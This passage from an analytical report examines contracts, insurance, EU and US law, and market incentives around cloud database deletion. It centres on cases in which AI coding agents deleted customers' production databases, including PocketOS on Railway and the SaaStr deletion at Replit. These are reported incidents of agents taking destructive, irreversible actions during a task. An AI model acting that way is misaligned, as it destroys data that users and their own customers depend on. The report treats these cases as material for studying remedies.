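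AWS promises that it generally won't remove a customer's data for 30 days after the customer closes its account. The agreement contains no similar promise for a customer who deletes a single database.

### What a customer could recover

| | AWS | Railway, enterprise terms | Supabase, July 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Excludes the value of the customer's content | Excludes loss and recovery of data | Excludes loss and recovery of data |
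| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Most the provider would pay | 12 months' fees for the service involved | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| If the provider was grossly negligent | No limit for EU customers; elsewhere, the limits apply unless the law forbids them | No limit | Three times 12 months' fees |

The exclusions matter more than the caps. Suppose a Supabase customer pays $500 a month and loses data worth $50,000. The cap is $6,000, but the customer may get less because the contract excludes liability for lost data, lost business and often the cost of recovery. If Supabase had been grossly negligent, the exclusions would not apply, but the customer could still receive no more than $18,000.

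California law governs the Railway and Supabase contracts. Its courts describe gross negligence as a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. A customer in Crane's position could point out that the same API call had destroyed another customer's production data 11 days earlier, and that Railway's staff knew. Railway could reply that its documentation described the deletion as immediate. Eleven days is a short time to change an API, so a gross negligence claim would probably fail. It would be stronger against a provider that had left such a call unchanged for a year after several losses.

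Railway's enterprise customers can also get credit for downtime, up to a full month's fees if the service is available less than 95% of the time. PocketOS was without its data for about two days, which would be roughly 93% availability in a 30-day month. But Railway owes the credit only for defects in its service, and it could argue that the service worked as documented. PocketOS also may not have been an enterprise customer. Other customers accept Railway's *Terms of Service*, which, according to Railway's summary, include caps on damages, compulsory arbitration and a waiver of class actions.

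Caps are reasonable because, without them, a provider would have to charge every customer more to cover the most valuable data. But under these exclusions, a provider that destroys data immediately faces about the same legal cost as one that keeps it for a week.

Legislation can change these limits. AWS revised its liability wording for EU customers on 9 September 2025, three days before the EU's Data Act began to apply. Under that law, a business that imposes certain data-related terms on another can't use them to escape liability for gross negligence. AWS referred only to "applicable law", but the timing suggests a connection.

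Terms can also become less favourable to customers. In October 2026, Supabase added a section to its terms about beta releases, which are features it has not finished testing. According to ConductAtlas, Supabase accepts no liability for data lost in these releases and may delete without notice all customer data submitted to them.

### What the agent's maker accepts

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, users who allow automatic code execution assume all the risks, including data loss. Users who review the code first would still bear the loss, because a clause that ConductAtlas quotes from the September 2026 version assigns them all risks of using Cursor's suggestions. By then a much larger company had acquired Cursor, as Hall (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI completes its Cursor acquisition following Grok Bot and Grok 4.6 release*, but the terms still left the risk with customers.

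Anthropic's terms for individual users make the user responsible for all "Actions" taken on their behalf, such as changing software or processing data. Its commercial terms make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, the commercial terms also exclude liability for lost data and cap damages at 12 months' payments. ConductAtlas counts clauses of this type on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so a customer is unlikely to find much better terms by switching suppliers.

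Crane reached Anthropic's model through Cursor, so he may have had no contract with Anthropic for that work. He could still sue for negligence, but American courts often refuse to compensate financial losses when nobody was hurt and no physical property was damaged.

Under these contracts, it matters much less to the customer whether Cursor or Railway was more at fault, because both the provider and the agent's maker treat the agent's call as the customer's act. Vercel says its updated terms "clarify shared responsibility" when its own AI or a connected outside tool acts on an account.

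### The customer's own customers

The car rental firms that used PocketOS had no contract with Railway, so they could claim only what PocketOS's own terms allowed. Suppose that 40 firms each lost $1,500 in staff time and missed rentals, and that each paid PocketOS $200 a month. If PocketOS capped its liability at a year's fees, or $2,400 per firm, and did not exclude lost business, each firm could recover its whole loss and PocketOS would owe $60,000. If PocketOS paid Railway $500 a month, it could recover at most a year's fees, or $6,000, and probably nothing.

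If PocketOS excluded liability for lost business, as its suppliers do, the rental firms would bear the loss. Drivers who arrived to find no booking might bear some of it too, although consumer law in many countries limits rental firms' ability to avoid refunding them.

A rental firm could also try to sue the provider, since the firm never agreed to the provider's cap. But the provider's contract with its customer includes an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs and damages. AWS customers must indemnify AWS, as far as the law allows, against outside claims about activity in their accounts. Railway and Supabase require an indemnity when a claim results from the customer's negligence, which might include leaving a powerful token in an unrelated file.

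The caps don't apply to a customer's indemnity payments, so in most cases the customer could owe the provider an unlimited amount, while the provider owes the customer no more than a year's fees. AWS makes an exception for EU customers to the extent that AWS's gross negligence caused the loss.

### Lawsuits and insurance

The day after the deletion, Crane wrote, "We've contacted legal counsel," in a post that the hosting company ETC Maryland later republished. After his data was restored, he praised Railway's chief executive for stepping in quickly. Railway was by then working with him to improve its platform, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

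No lawsuit, settlement or insurance payment over the four publicised deletions appears to have become public. Most or all of the data was recovered in each case, and the remaining losses may have been smaller than the cost of a lawyer. The parties may also have settled privately. Supabase's terms send most disputes to arbitration, and AWS's terms for several countries, including India and Brazil, require both sides to keep the existence of an arbitration secret.

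Insurance may not cover the loss. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, points out that cyber policies are generally written for break-ins. If a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials, that may not trigger the policy. Some insurers have added clauses confirming that a security failure still counts as one when AI causes it, but an agent's use of a valid token may not be a security failure at all.

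Even a policy that covers AI may pay much less than its headline limit. In Salangsang's example, a company with $5 million of cover could receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. Other kinds of policy are becoming narrower. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard wording for many American insurers released its first generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Some insurers have sought approval to exclude every AI-related claim from policies that cover professional mistakes.

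Some insurers also refuse to cover a single AI failure that harms many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 connected claims caused by one AI provider's error. If a faulty model update led agents to delete thousands of databases in a day, the affected companies might have little cover for their losses.

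Some cyber policies offer separate cover for system failures not caused by an attack, and this cover may include staff mistakes. A company that uses agents could ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the cover also includes deletions by the company's own agents.

### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law, so it doesn't cover the four publicised deletions. The directive treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it as an online service. People who suffer a loss covered by the directive must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms.

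The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only individuals can claim, and not for data used for professional purposes. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, add that even partly professional use rules out a claim. PocketOS would have no claim, both because it is a company and because it lost business records. The owner of the personal website on Supabase would have a better chance if a similar deletion happened under the new law and the site was purely a hobby.

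Even that owner would have to show that the product was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts have yet to decide whether that safety includes a delay before deletion. A claimant could cite Neon's seven-day recovery period for deleted projects as evidence of what customers can reasonably expect. The provider could answer that a database works properly when it carries out a valid command, and that any defect was in the agent.

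The recitals also give providers a reason to keep copies. Under them, losing data does not automatically cause a financial loss if the person can get it back for free, for example from a backup. A provider that lets customers restore deleted data at no charge could therefore owe them little or nothing under the directive. This incentive applies only to private users' data, though, and most of the data that agents can delete on these services probably belongs to businesses.

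### Secure defaults in law and official guidance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to regulating defaults themselves. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must supply products with a "secure by default configuration", unless they agree otherwise with a business customer on a tailor-made product. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

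The Act covers hardware and software products, and any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and the product needs to work. It generally doesn't cover a cloud database that customers rent. But a provider's command-line tool is software that customers download, and it can't create or delete anything without the provider's API. Regulators could conclude that the API is part of the product, which would extend the duty to some cloud defaults. They would still have to decide whether "secure" includes protection against an authorised user's mistakes, since the Act mainly addresses cybersecurity.

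Cloud services instead fall under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which requires medium-sized and large providers to manage risks to their own systems, including through backups and disaster recovery. The directive may lead them to keep more backups, but it gives customers no right to have a database restored after they or their agents delete it.

The main official statement on defaults in the United States is voluntary guidance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI published it with agencies from six allied countries in April 2023 and expanded it that October. The agencies urged software makers to turn on important protections by default and at no extra charge. They also suggested replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safer, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of turning protections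 off.

By that standard, AWS would turn on deletion protection for every new RDS database, including those created through the API, and its documentation would explain when it was safe to turn it off. It is harder to judge whether charging customers for a longer recovery history meets the standard, because the agencies were thinking of protections against intruders, such as multi-factor login, which cost less per customer to provide than a long history does.

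Official advice on agents has also concentrated on attacks. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully stop hidden instructions from misleading AI models. It advised them to use ordinary controls that don't depend on the model's judgement to limit what the model can do. The same limits would help against mistakes that no attacker caused. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including how far they can already undo an agent's unwanted actions. The request included recovery in agent security but created no duty for providers.

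### Keeping deleted data and the right to erasure

A provider that keeps deleted data can conflict with privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data "without undue delay". The company normally has one month to tell them what it has done, or up to three months for complex requests. If a customer deletes a person's record but the database history keeps it for another week, the erasure is not yet complete.

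The same law also requires companies to protect personal data from accidental loss and, where appropriate, to be able to restore it promptly after an incident. An agent's mistaken deletion of customer records can count as a personal data breach, even if nobody outside the company saw them. The company then has 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Restoring the data quickly lowers that risk. Keeping no copies would make erasure simpler but could put the company in breach of its duties to protect and restore data.

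A short, documented retention window can reconcile these duties. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts that erased data may remain in backups for a time before the company overwrites them. The company must tell people clearly what will happen to the copies and not use the data for anything else in the meantime. Suppose a person asks for erasure on 1 June and the company deletes the live record the next day. With a seven-day history, the last copy disappears on 9 June, well within the month. If the company also has a Railway monthly backup from 1 June, that copy lasts until 29 August, which is harder to justify.

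Restoring a database can also undo an erasure. If an agent drops a table on 5 June and the company restores a backup from 1 June, a record the company erased on 2 June comes back. The company can keep a list of erased record numbers outside the database and delete those records again after every restore. An agent that performs the restore needs an instruction to check the list.

The provider usually handles personal data on the customer's instructions, so the contract should state how long the provider keeps deleted data and when it destroys the last copy. A customer who accepts a 48-hour deletion delay in the contract makes that delay part of its instructions.

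A provider may delete data immediately even when privacy law doesn't require it. Neon's seven-day recovery period excludes projects that contain health data covered by HIPAA, but HIPAA does not appear to forbid such a period. It gives patients no general right to have their records erased, and its security rules require healthcare organisations to keep retrievable copies of electronic records. Neon may have contractual or security reasons for the exception.

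## Whether the market rewards safer defaults

Under their contracts and current law, providers owe business customers little when an agent makes a mistake. Any reward for keeping deleted data therefore has to come from the market, through winning customers, retaining them or being able to charge them more.

### Railway before and after the publicity

Two Railway customers lost production data through the same API call, eleven days apart. After the first loss, on 13 April 2026, a Railway employee told the user antjanlaban that the deletion was permanent, as documented, and Railway's system later marked the inactive thread as solved. After the second loss, at PocketOS, became public, Railway changed the API within days.

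The two cases differed in more than publicity. The first thread doesn't mention an agent, whereas Railway said it made the change because an agent had deleted a production database. The company may have seen a person's mistaken deletion as the customer's own error, and noticed a new danger only when an agent did the same thing. PocketOS's loss was also the second in two weeks, and its founder reached the chief executive directly. The change was also unusually easy because Railway had already built the delay for its dashboard.

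The Railway case shows that a provider can adopt a safer default within days, and that a private complaint had not produced the change in eleven days. A single case doesn't establish that publicity was necessary, or that Railway would have lost business by doing nothing.

Some customers put pressure on Railway. After reading Crane's post, a customer named sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would fix the problems behind it. Another customer had already added a second backup system to their project, and customers also asked for narrower API keys. When an employee confirmed the new two-day grace period, sungkhum replied, "Perfect, thank you!"

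These customers complained and stayed. Nobody has published how many customers left. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that an attack in October affected at most about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total, which implies that Railway had roughly 5.4 million. But a workspace isn't the same as a paying customer, and a single total doesn't show how the number changed after April. The attack will also make it hard to tell why any customers left later.

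Replit separated its development and production databases after the SaaStr deletion, a second case of a provider adopting a safer default after a public embarrassment. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, Replit called this separation essential for building trust. However, Google Cloud turned on soft delete in 2024 and Neon introduced project recovery in 2025, apparently without a comparable scandal.

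Providers under public pressure also tend to fix only the fault that made headlines. Railway began delaying volume deletions, but it added no new default protection for dropped tables and left the confusing token menu in its documentation.

Upsun, a rival hosting service, used the incident in its marketing. Six days after the deletion, Qualls (2026), in *What happens when you delete everything?*, contrasted Crane's thirty-hour wait with a conference speaker's three-minute restore on Upsun. Upsun backs up production once a day by default and stores the copies separately. If a customer deletes a whole project, it keeps a final "tombstone" backup for between seven days and six months. Advertising these defaults suggests that Upsun thinks buyers want them. Railway's quick repair also earned some favourable coverage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*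 reported the recovery and the new delay together.

### What new customers want

According to Abdelwahab, Railway built for engineers during its first five years, but many of its customers now arrive through an agent, and their levels of experience vary much more. These customers need safe defaults most because they are the least likely to know which settings to change. But they are unlikely to ask about backups when they sign up, and they can see at once how quickly their application goes live.

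Providers have a reason to avoid anything that slows down a new user's first hour, such as having to choose a token's scope or name the one project an agent may open. This is a weak reason to avoid delayed deletion, which adds no step to the set-up.

Databricks announced in May 2025 that it would buy Neon, at a price The Wall Street Journal put at around $1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Databricks Boosts AI Agent Business With $1 Billion Neon Purchase*. Ghodsi, Databricks' chief executive, praised Neon for "agentic speed", pay-as-you-go pricing and the openness of the PostgreSQL community, a list that did not include recovery. The purchase shows that a database company can profit from being easy for agents to use, but not that buyers pay more for one that makes an agent's mistakes easy to undo.

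In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes to systems. This demand for control over agents may not extend to safer provider defaults, because someone who trusts an approval prompt may care less about what data the provider keeps after a deletion.

Expert buyers examine providers more closely. Developers at Evil Martians, a software consultancy, were three weeks from moving an application to Railway when they called off the move. *We stopped a Railway migration 3 weeks out* (Cherepanov, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) lists backups and rollback among the points to check before such a move, but that doesn't mean recovery settings were the deciding reason.

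Demand from large companies, however, may do little to improve the defaults for everyone else. A company with its own infrastructure team can turn on deletion protection or buy a longer recovery window, so providers sell these as options. Supabase and Replit, for example, reserve their longest recovery windows for more expensive plans. Enterprise demand therefore gives providers a clear reason to offer safer settings, but a much weaker reason to turn them on by default for hobbyists.

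### The lemons problem

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can drive out its better products. The seller of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that too little and stop selling. The average car for sale then gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

The same could happen with hosting. Suppose two providers each charge $20 a month, and one lengthens its default recovery history. The change costs the provider $2 per customer and is worth $3 to the average customer, who would gain by paying $22 for the safer service. But customers who can't tell the two services apart will choose the one at $20. The safer provider then has to absorb the cost or drop the protection.

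Default settings differ from the faults of a used car in that providers publish them. A buyer still has to know which settings matter and find them, which even an experienced user like Grigorev had not done. Published comparisons often don't help:

- Rhumb's *Supabase vs PlanetScale vs Neon for AI agents* (2026) scores databases on how well agents can run and access them. It warns that database failures are harder to recover from than ordinary API errors, yet compares neither deletion delays nor default recovery windows.
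- In a buyer's checklist on Railway's blog, Saraceno requires point-in-time recovery. Railway offers it, but leaves it off by default, so a service can meet this requirement while customers who change nothing have no such protection.
- Neon's *Which managed Postgres providers include point-in-time recovery* does list the different backup defaults of the RDS console and API. It shows that a comparison of defaults is feasible, but it comes from a competitor and leaves out what happens to the backups when a customer deletes the database.

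Independent measurements are also scarce, partly because of licence terms. Kaya and colleagues knew of no earlier published study that compared database engines by the damage an agent's mistake causes. They left out Microsoft's SQL Server because its licence requires the company's written approval before anyone publishes benchmark results.

The lemons argument works best for expensive protections, such as keeping a month of history for a busy database. It doesn't explain Railway's old API well, because the 48-hour delay costs so little that it would hardly have made Railway's prices uncompetitive. Inattention or reluctance to break customers' scripts is a more likely explanation.

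A provider could show that its defaults are safe by promising to restore any deleted database within a stated time or pay for the loss. This would work like a warranty on a good used car, which a seller of lemons can't afford to copy. AWS, Railway and Supabase instead disclaim liability for such losses in their contracts.

Even customers who understand every setting may buy too little protection, because some of the losses fall on people who didn't choose the provider. PocketOS chose Railway, but car rental firms and their customers bore much of the disruption. A company like PocketOS has a reason to avoid angering those firms, since that could hurt its revenue and reputation. It has less reason to pay to prevent losses that fall on them and don't affect its own business.

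### Recovery as a paid feature

Providers also sell recovery, which gives them a reason to leave it out of the basic product. Steinke (2025), writing from inside Neon in *Why We No Longer Lock Premium Features*, says a database company can either put its most valuable features in expensive plans to drive upgrades or give them to the users who need them. Steinke's price table shows an unnamed competitor charging $100 a month for point-in-time recovery on top of a $25 plan. Steinke objects that a flat fee charges small customers as much as large ones, and presents Neon's charge per GB of changes as fairer. Neon still reserves recovery windows longer than seven days for its Scale plan.

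A case at Supabase suggests that a provider can back up a customer's data and charge for access to the backups, even after the original data is lost. In July 2026, Hamdoun (2026) ran a set-up script against a production project on the free plan and lost all the application's data. Another user advised upgrading to the Pro plan, saying that customers who upgraded found seven daily backups from before the upgrade. According to that user, this had worked for dozens of people, although Supabase neither documents nor guarantees it.

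If that is right, Supabase was already paying to store the copies, and the upgrade only gave customers access to them. Charging for access could be profitable, since someone who has just lost a database will readily pay for a month of Pro. But Supabase may just as well keep the copies for its own purposes, without having planned to sell upgrades this way. A free customer who doesn't find the right forum thread may give up on data that still exists.

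### Two defaults on the same technology

Replit's production databases run on Neon, so the two companies offer a test of these incentives. Until October 2025, new Neon projects started with the longest restore window their plan allowed. Neon then cut the default to one day on paid plans, from seven days on Launch and 30 days on Scale. The free plan's default stayed at six hours, which was already its limit. Neon announced the change in two sentences of a changelog, *Console improvements, infrastructure updates, and E2E testing guides* (2025), and gave no reason.

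One possible explanation is that agents were creating about 80% of Neon's databases by then, and a test database that lasts a minute doesn't need a month of history. But such a database also produces almost no history, so a long default costs almost nothing. The default matters for databases with many writes, which are more likely to hold data worth keeping.

Neon's pricing could explain the change at least as well. *Neon's New Pricing, Explained* (Jerome, 2025), published two months earlier, lists restore history as a separate charge. At Neon's price, restore history for a database with 1 GB of changes a day would cost $6 a month with a 30-day window and 20 cents with a one-day window. Neon's *Cost optimization* lists a seven-day window as one reason a small database can have an unexpectedly high bill. A short default prevents such surprises and makes Neon look cheaper in the first month.

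The shorter default also reduces what Neon earns from history. A provider that sells recovery as a flat-fee add-on has a reason to keep the default short so that customers buy the add-on, but Neon would earn more by keeping the long default and billing for it. Selling recovery is therefore not a convincing motive for the change, unless Neon expected lower bills to attract enough new customers.

Replit doesn't give a reason for its seven-day default either, and its customers had also complained about database costs. Its own agent sets up databases for them, so a provider can have many agent-made databases without having to choose a short default.

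Replit may have more to lose from a deletion. When its agent destroys data in its database, the customer can blame only Replit, and such a deletion brought the company bad press in 2025. Its less expert customers are also unlikely to extend the window themselves. Both points are guesses, and it is unclear whether Replit set the seven-day default before or after the SaaStr incident. Replit (2026) added scheduled daily backups in September, but customers have to turn them on.

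Aptible, another hosting company, did explain a similar change. Its *New Default Backup Retention Policy* (2024) cut the number of backups it keeps by default more than sixfold to save on costs. The new default still reaches back six years, with 30 daily, 12 monthly and 6 yearly copies, and Aptible still keeps final backups. A provider can therefore cut costs by keeping fewer old copies instead of discarding everything older than a day. Neon could add a few cheap snapshots to its one-day default.

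### When the agent chooses the provider

If agents choose the database as well as create it, providers have to appeal to them. *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Amplifying, 2026) ran Claude Code with the model Fable 5 on four new software projects and recorded 810 responses to requests that named no product, such as "where should I deploy this". For databases, the agent usually picked PostgreSQL and left open where to run it. It chose Supabase outright in 13% of database answers and named no hosting provider in 40%.

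When the agent explained its choices, it mentioned generous free tiers, products that bundle several functions, and sign-up requirements. In one case it wrote its own login system because Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". Railway lost ground in Python projects, partly to Docker and Render. The PocketOS deletion did not cause this, because it happened three months after the model's training data ended in January 2026.

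A larger study by Armature, a marketing company, covered 5,292 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), the three agents chose the same supplier for the same task only 42% of the time, but Neon accounted for 66% of database picks. Amplifying's agent never picked Neon outright, probably because Amplifying counted PostgreSQL itself as the choice, while Armature counted companies. Amplifying and Armature both sell services to suppliers that want agents to choose them.

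Armature's study offers one hint that retention can affect which product an agent picks. Agents repeatedly chose Postmark over Mailgun, a competing email service, after reading "1-day retention" in the description of Mailgun's free plan. That limit doesn't concern database restores, but the result suggests that an agent may reject a product over a retention figure it comes across. Neon won most of the database picks even though it keeps a day of history or less by default. The agents may not have read about that default, or it may not have affected their choice.

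Academic work points to habit as another influence. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that more than 78% of the code that seven older models wrote for speech recognition used Google's services. Models don't always favour their owner's services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found that Amazon's Nova Pro leaned towards AWS in most tests, while Amazon's Nova-2 Lite leaned away from AWS in two.

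None of these studies varied the recovery settings to see whether the agents' choices changed, so whether agents favor providers with safer defaults remains untested. Because agents have habits from training, a provider that improved its defaults today might not benefit until the next generation of models, unless the agent looked the provider up. Codex searched the web in 94% of Armature's sessions, but Claude Code did so in only about 30%.

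Customers can influence the choice. Ong, in *How AI coding agents choose your stack*, lists user settings among the forces that shape it, alongside training data, the working environment and suppliers' influence. A company could instruct its agents to consider only hosts that keep deleted databases for a week. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) sets out a plan to test whether such instructions affect agents' choices between buying a service and writing their own.

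### Remedies

Disclosure would be the easiest remedy. Next to its prices, a provider could list how long after deletion a customer on default settings can recover a database, and how long for a table. It could also state whether the token that deletes the data can turn off the protection. People might skip this information, but an agent can read it for ten providers in a few seconds.

Agents might even give such a label too much weight. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models on more than 80,000 shopping decisions. Changing the price, ratings or order of products, or adding a nudge, shifted the models' choices by as much as 90 percentage points, compared with less than 10 for people. If agents choose databases the way these models chose products, a published recovery rating could redirect a lot of business.

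If safer defaults won customers, providers would have a reason to exaggerate how safe theirs are. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market in which agents had to choose tools from short descriptions written by sellers' agents, and those descriptions distorted the market. Somebody independent would therefore have to check providers' claims by deleting a test database on each service and trying to recover it. Kaya and colleagues used Jepsen, a project that tests databases and publishes the results, as their model for this. Licences that restrict benchmarks would make such testing harder.

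A common standard would go further by setting a minimum. If every provider had to keep deleted databases for 48 hours, the safer provider in the $20 example could no longer lose customers to a rival that saved money by omitting the protection. The usual certifications don't set such a minimum. A SOC 2 audit, which many corporate buyers ask for, can examine whether a provider makes backups and tests its recovery, but it doesn't set a minimum retention period for customers who keep the default settings.

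AWS's Security Hub checks customers' accounts against recommended settings. It flags an RDS database that lacks deletion protection or keeps less than seven days of backups. AWS's own API creates a database that fails both checks when the caller leaves those settings out. AWS therefore has a standard for these settings, but Security Hub applies it to the customer's configuration and not to the provider's default.

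A minimum suits protections that cost little and help nearly everyone, such as a deletion delay with an exception for disposable test data. It suits long histories less well because their cost and value vary widely between customers. Clear disclosure would serve those customers better.

Insurers could charge less when a customer's provider keeps deleted data, or refuse cover when it doesn't. If enough insured customers asked about this, a provider might change its default. But insurers set prices from past losses, and the public incident collections seldom record which recovery settings were on. A discount also has no effect if the policy excludes an agent's mistakes.

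Purchasing rules need less data. A government or large company can make a safe default a condition of its contract, but the wording matters. If the condition covers only the buyer's own account, the provider can offer the protection as an option and leave the default unchanged for everyone else. Small customers benefit too if the contract requires the safe default for every new account, including those that agents open through the API. The buyer has its own reason to ask for this, since its employees and their agents may open accounts that the purchasing department doesn't know about.

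Companies that buy from a cloud provider's customers can use the same method. A car rental firm can't negotiate with Railway, but before it signs with a booking service, it can ask how long after a deletion the service can still recover a database, and ask to see the result of its last practice restore.
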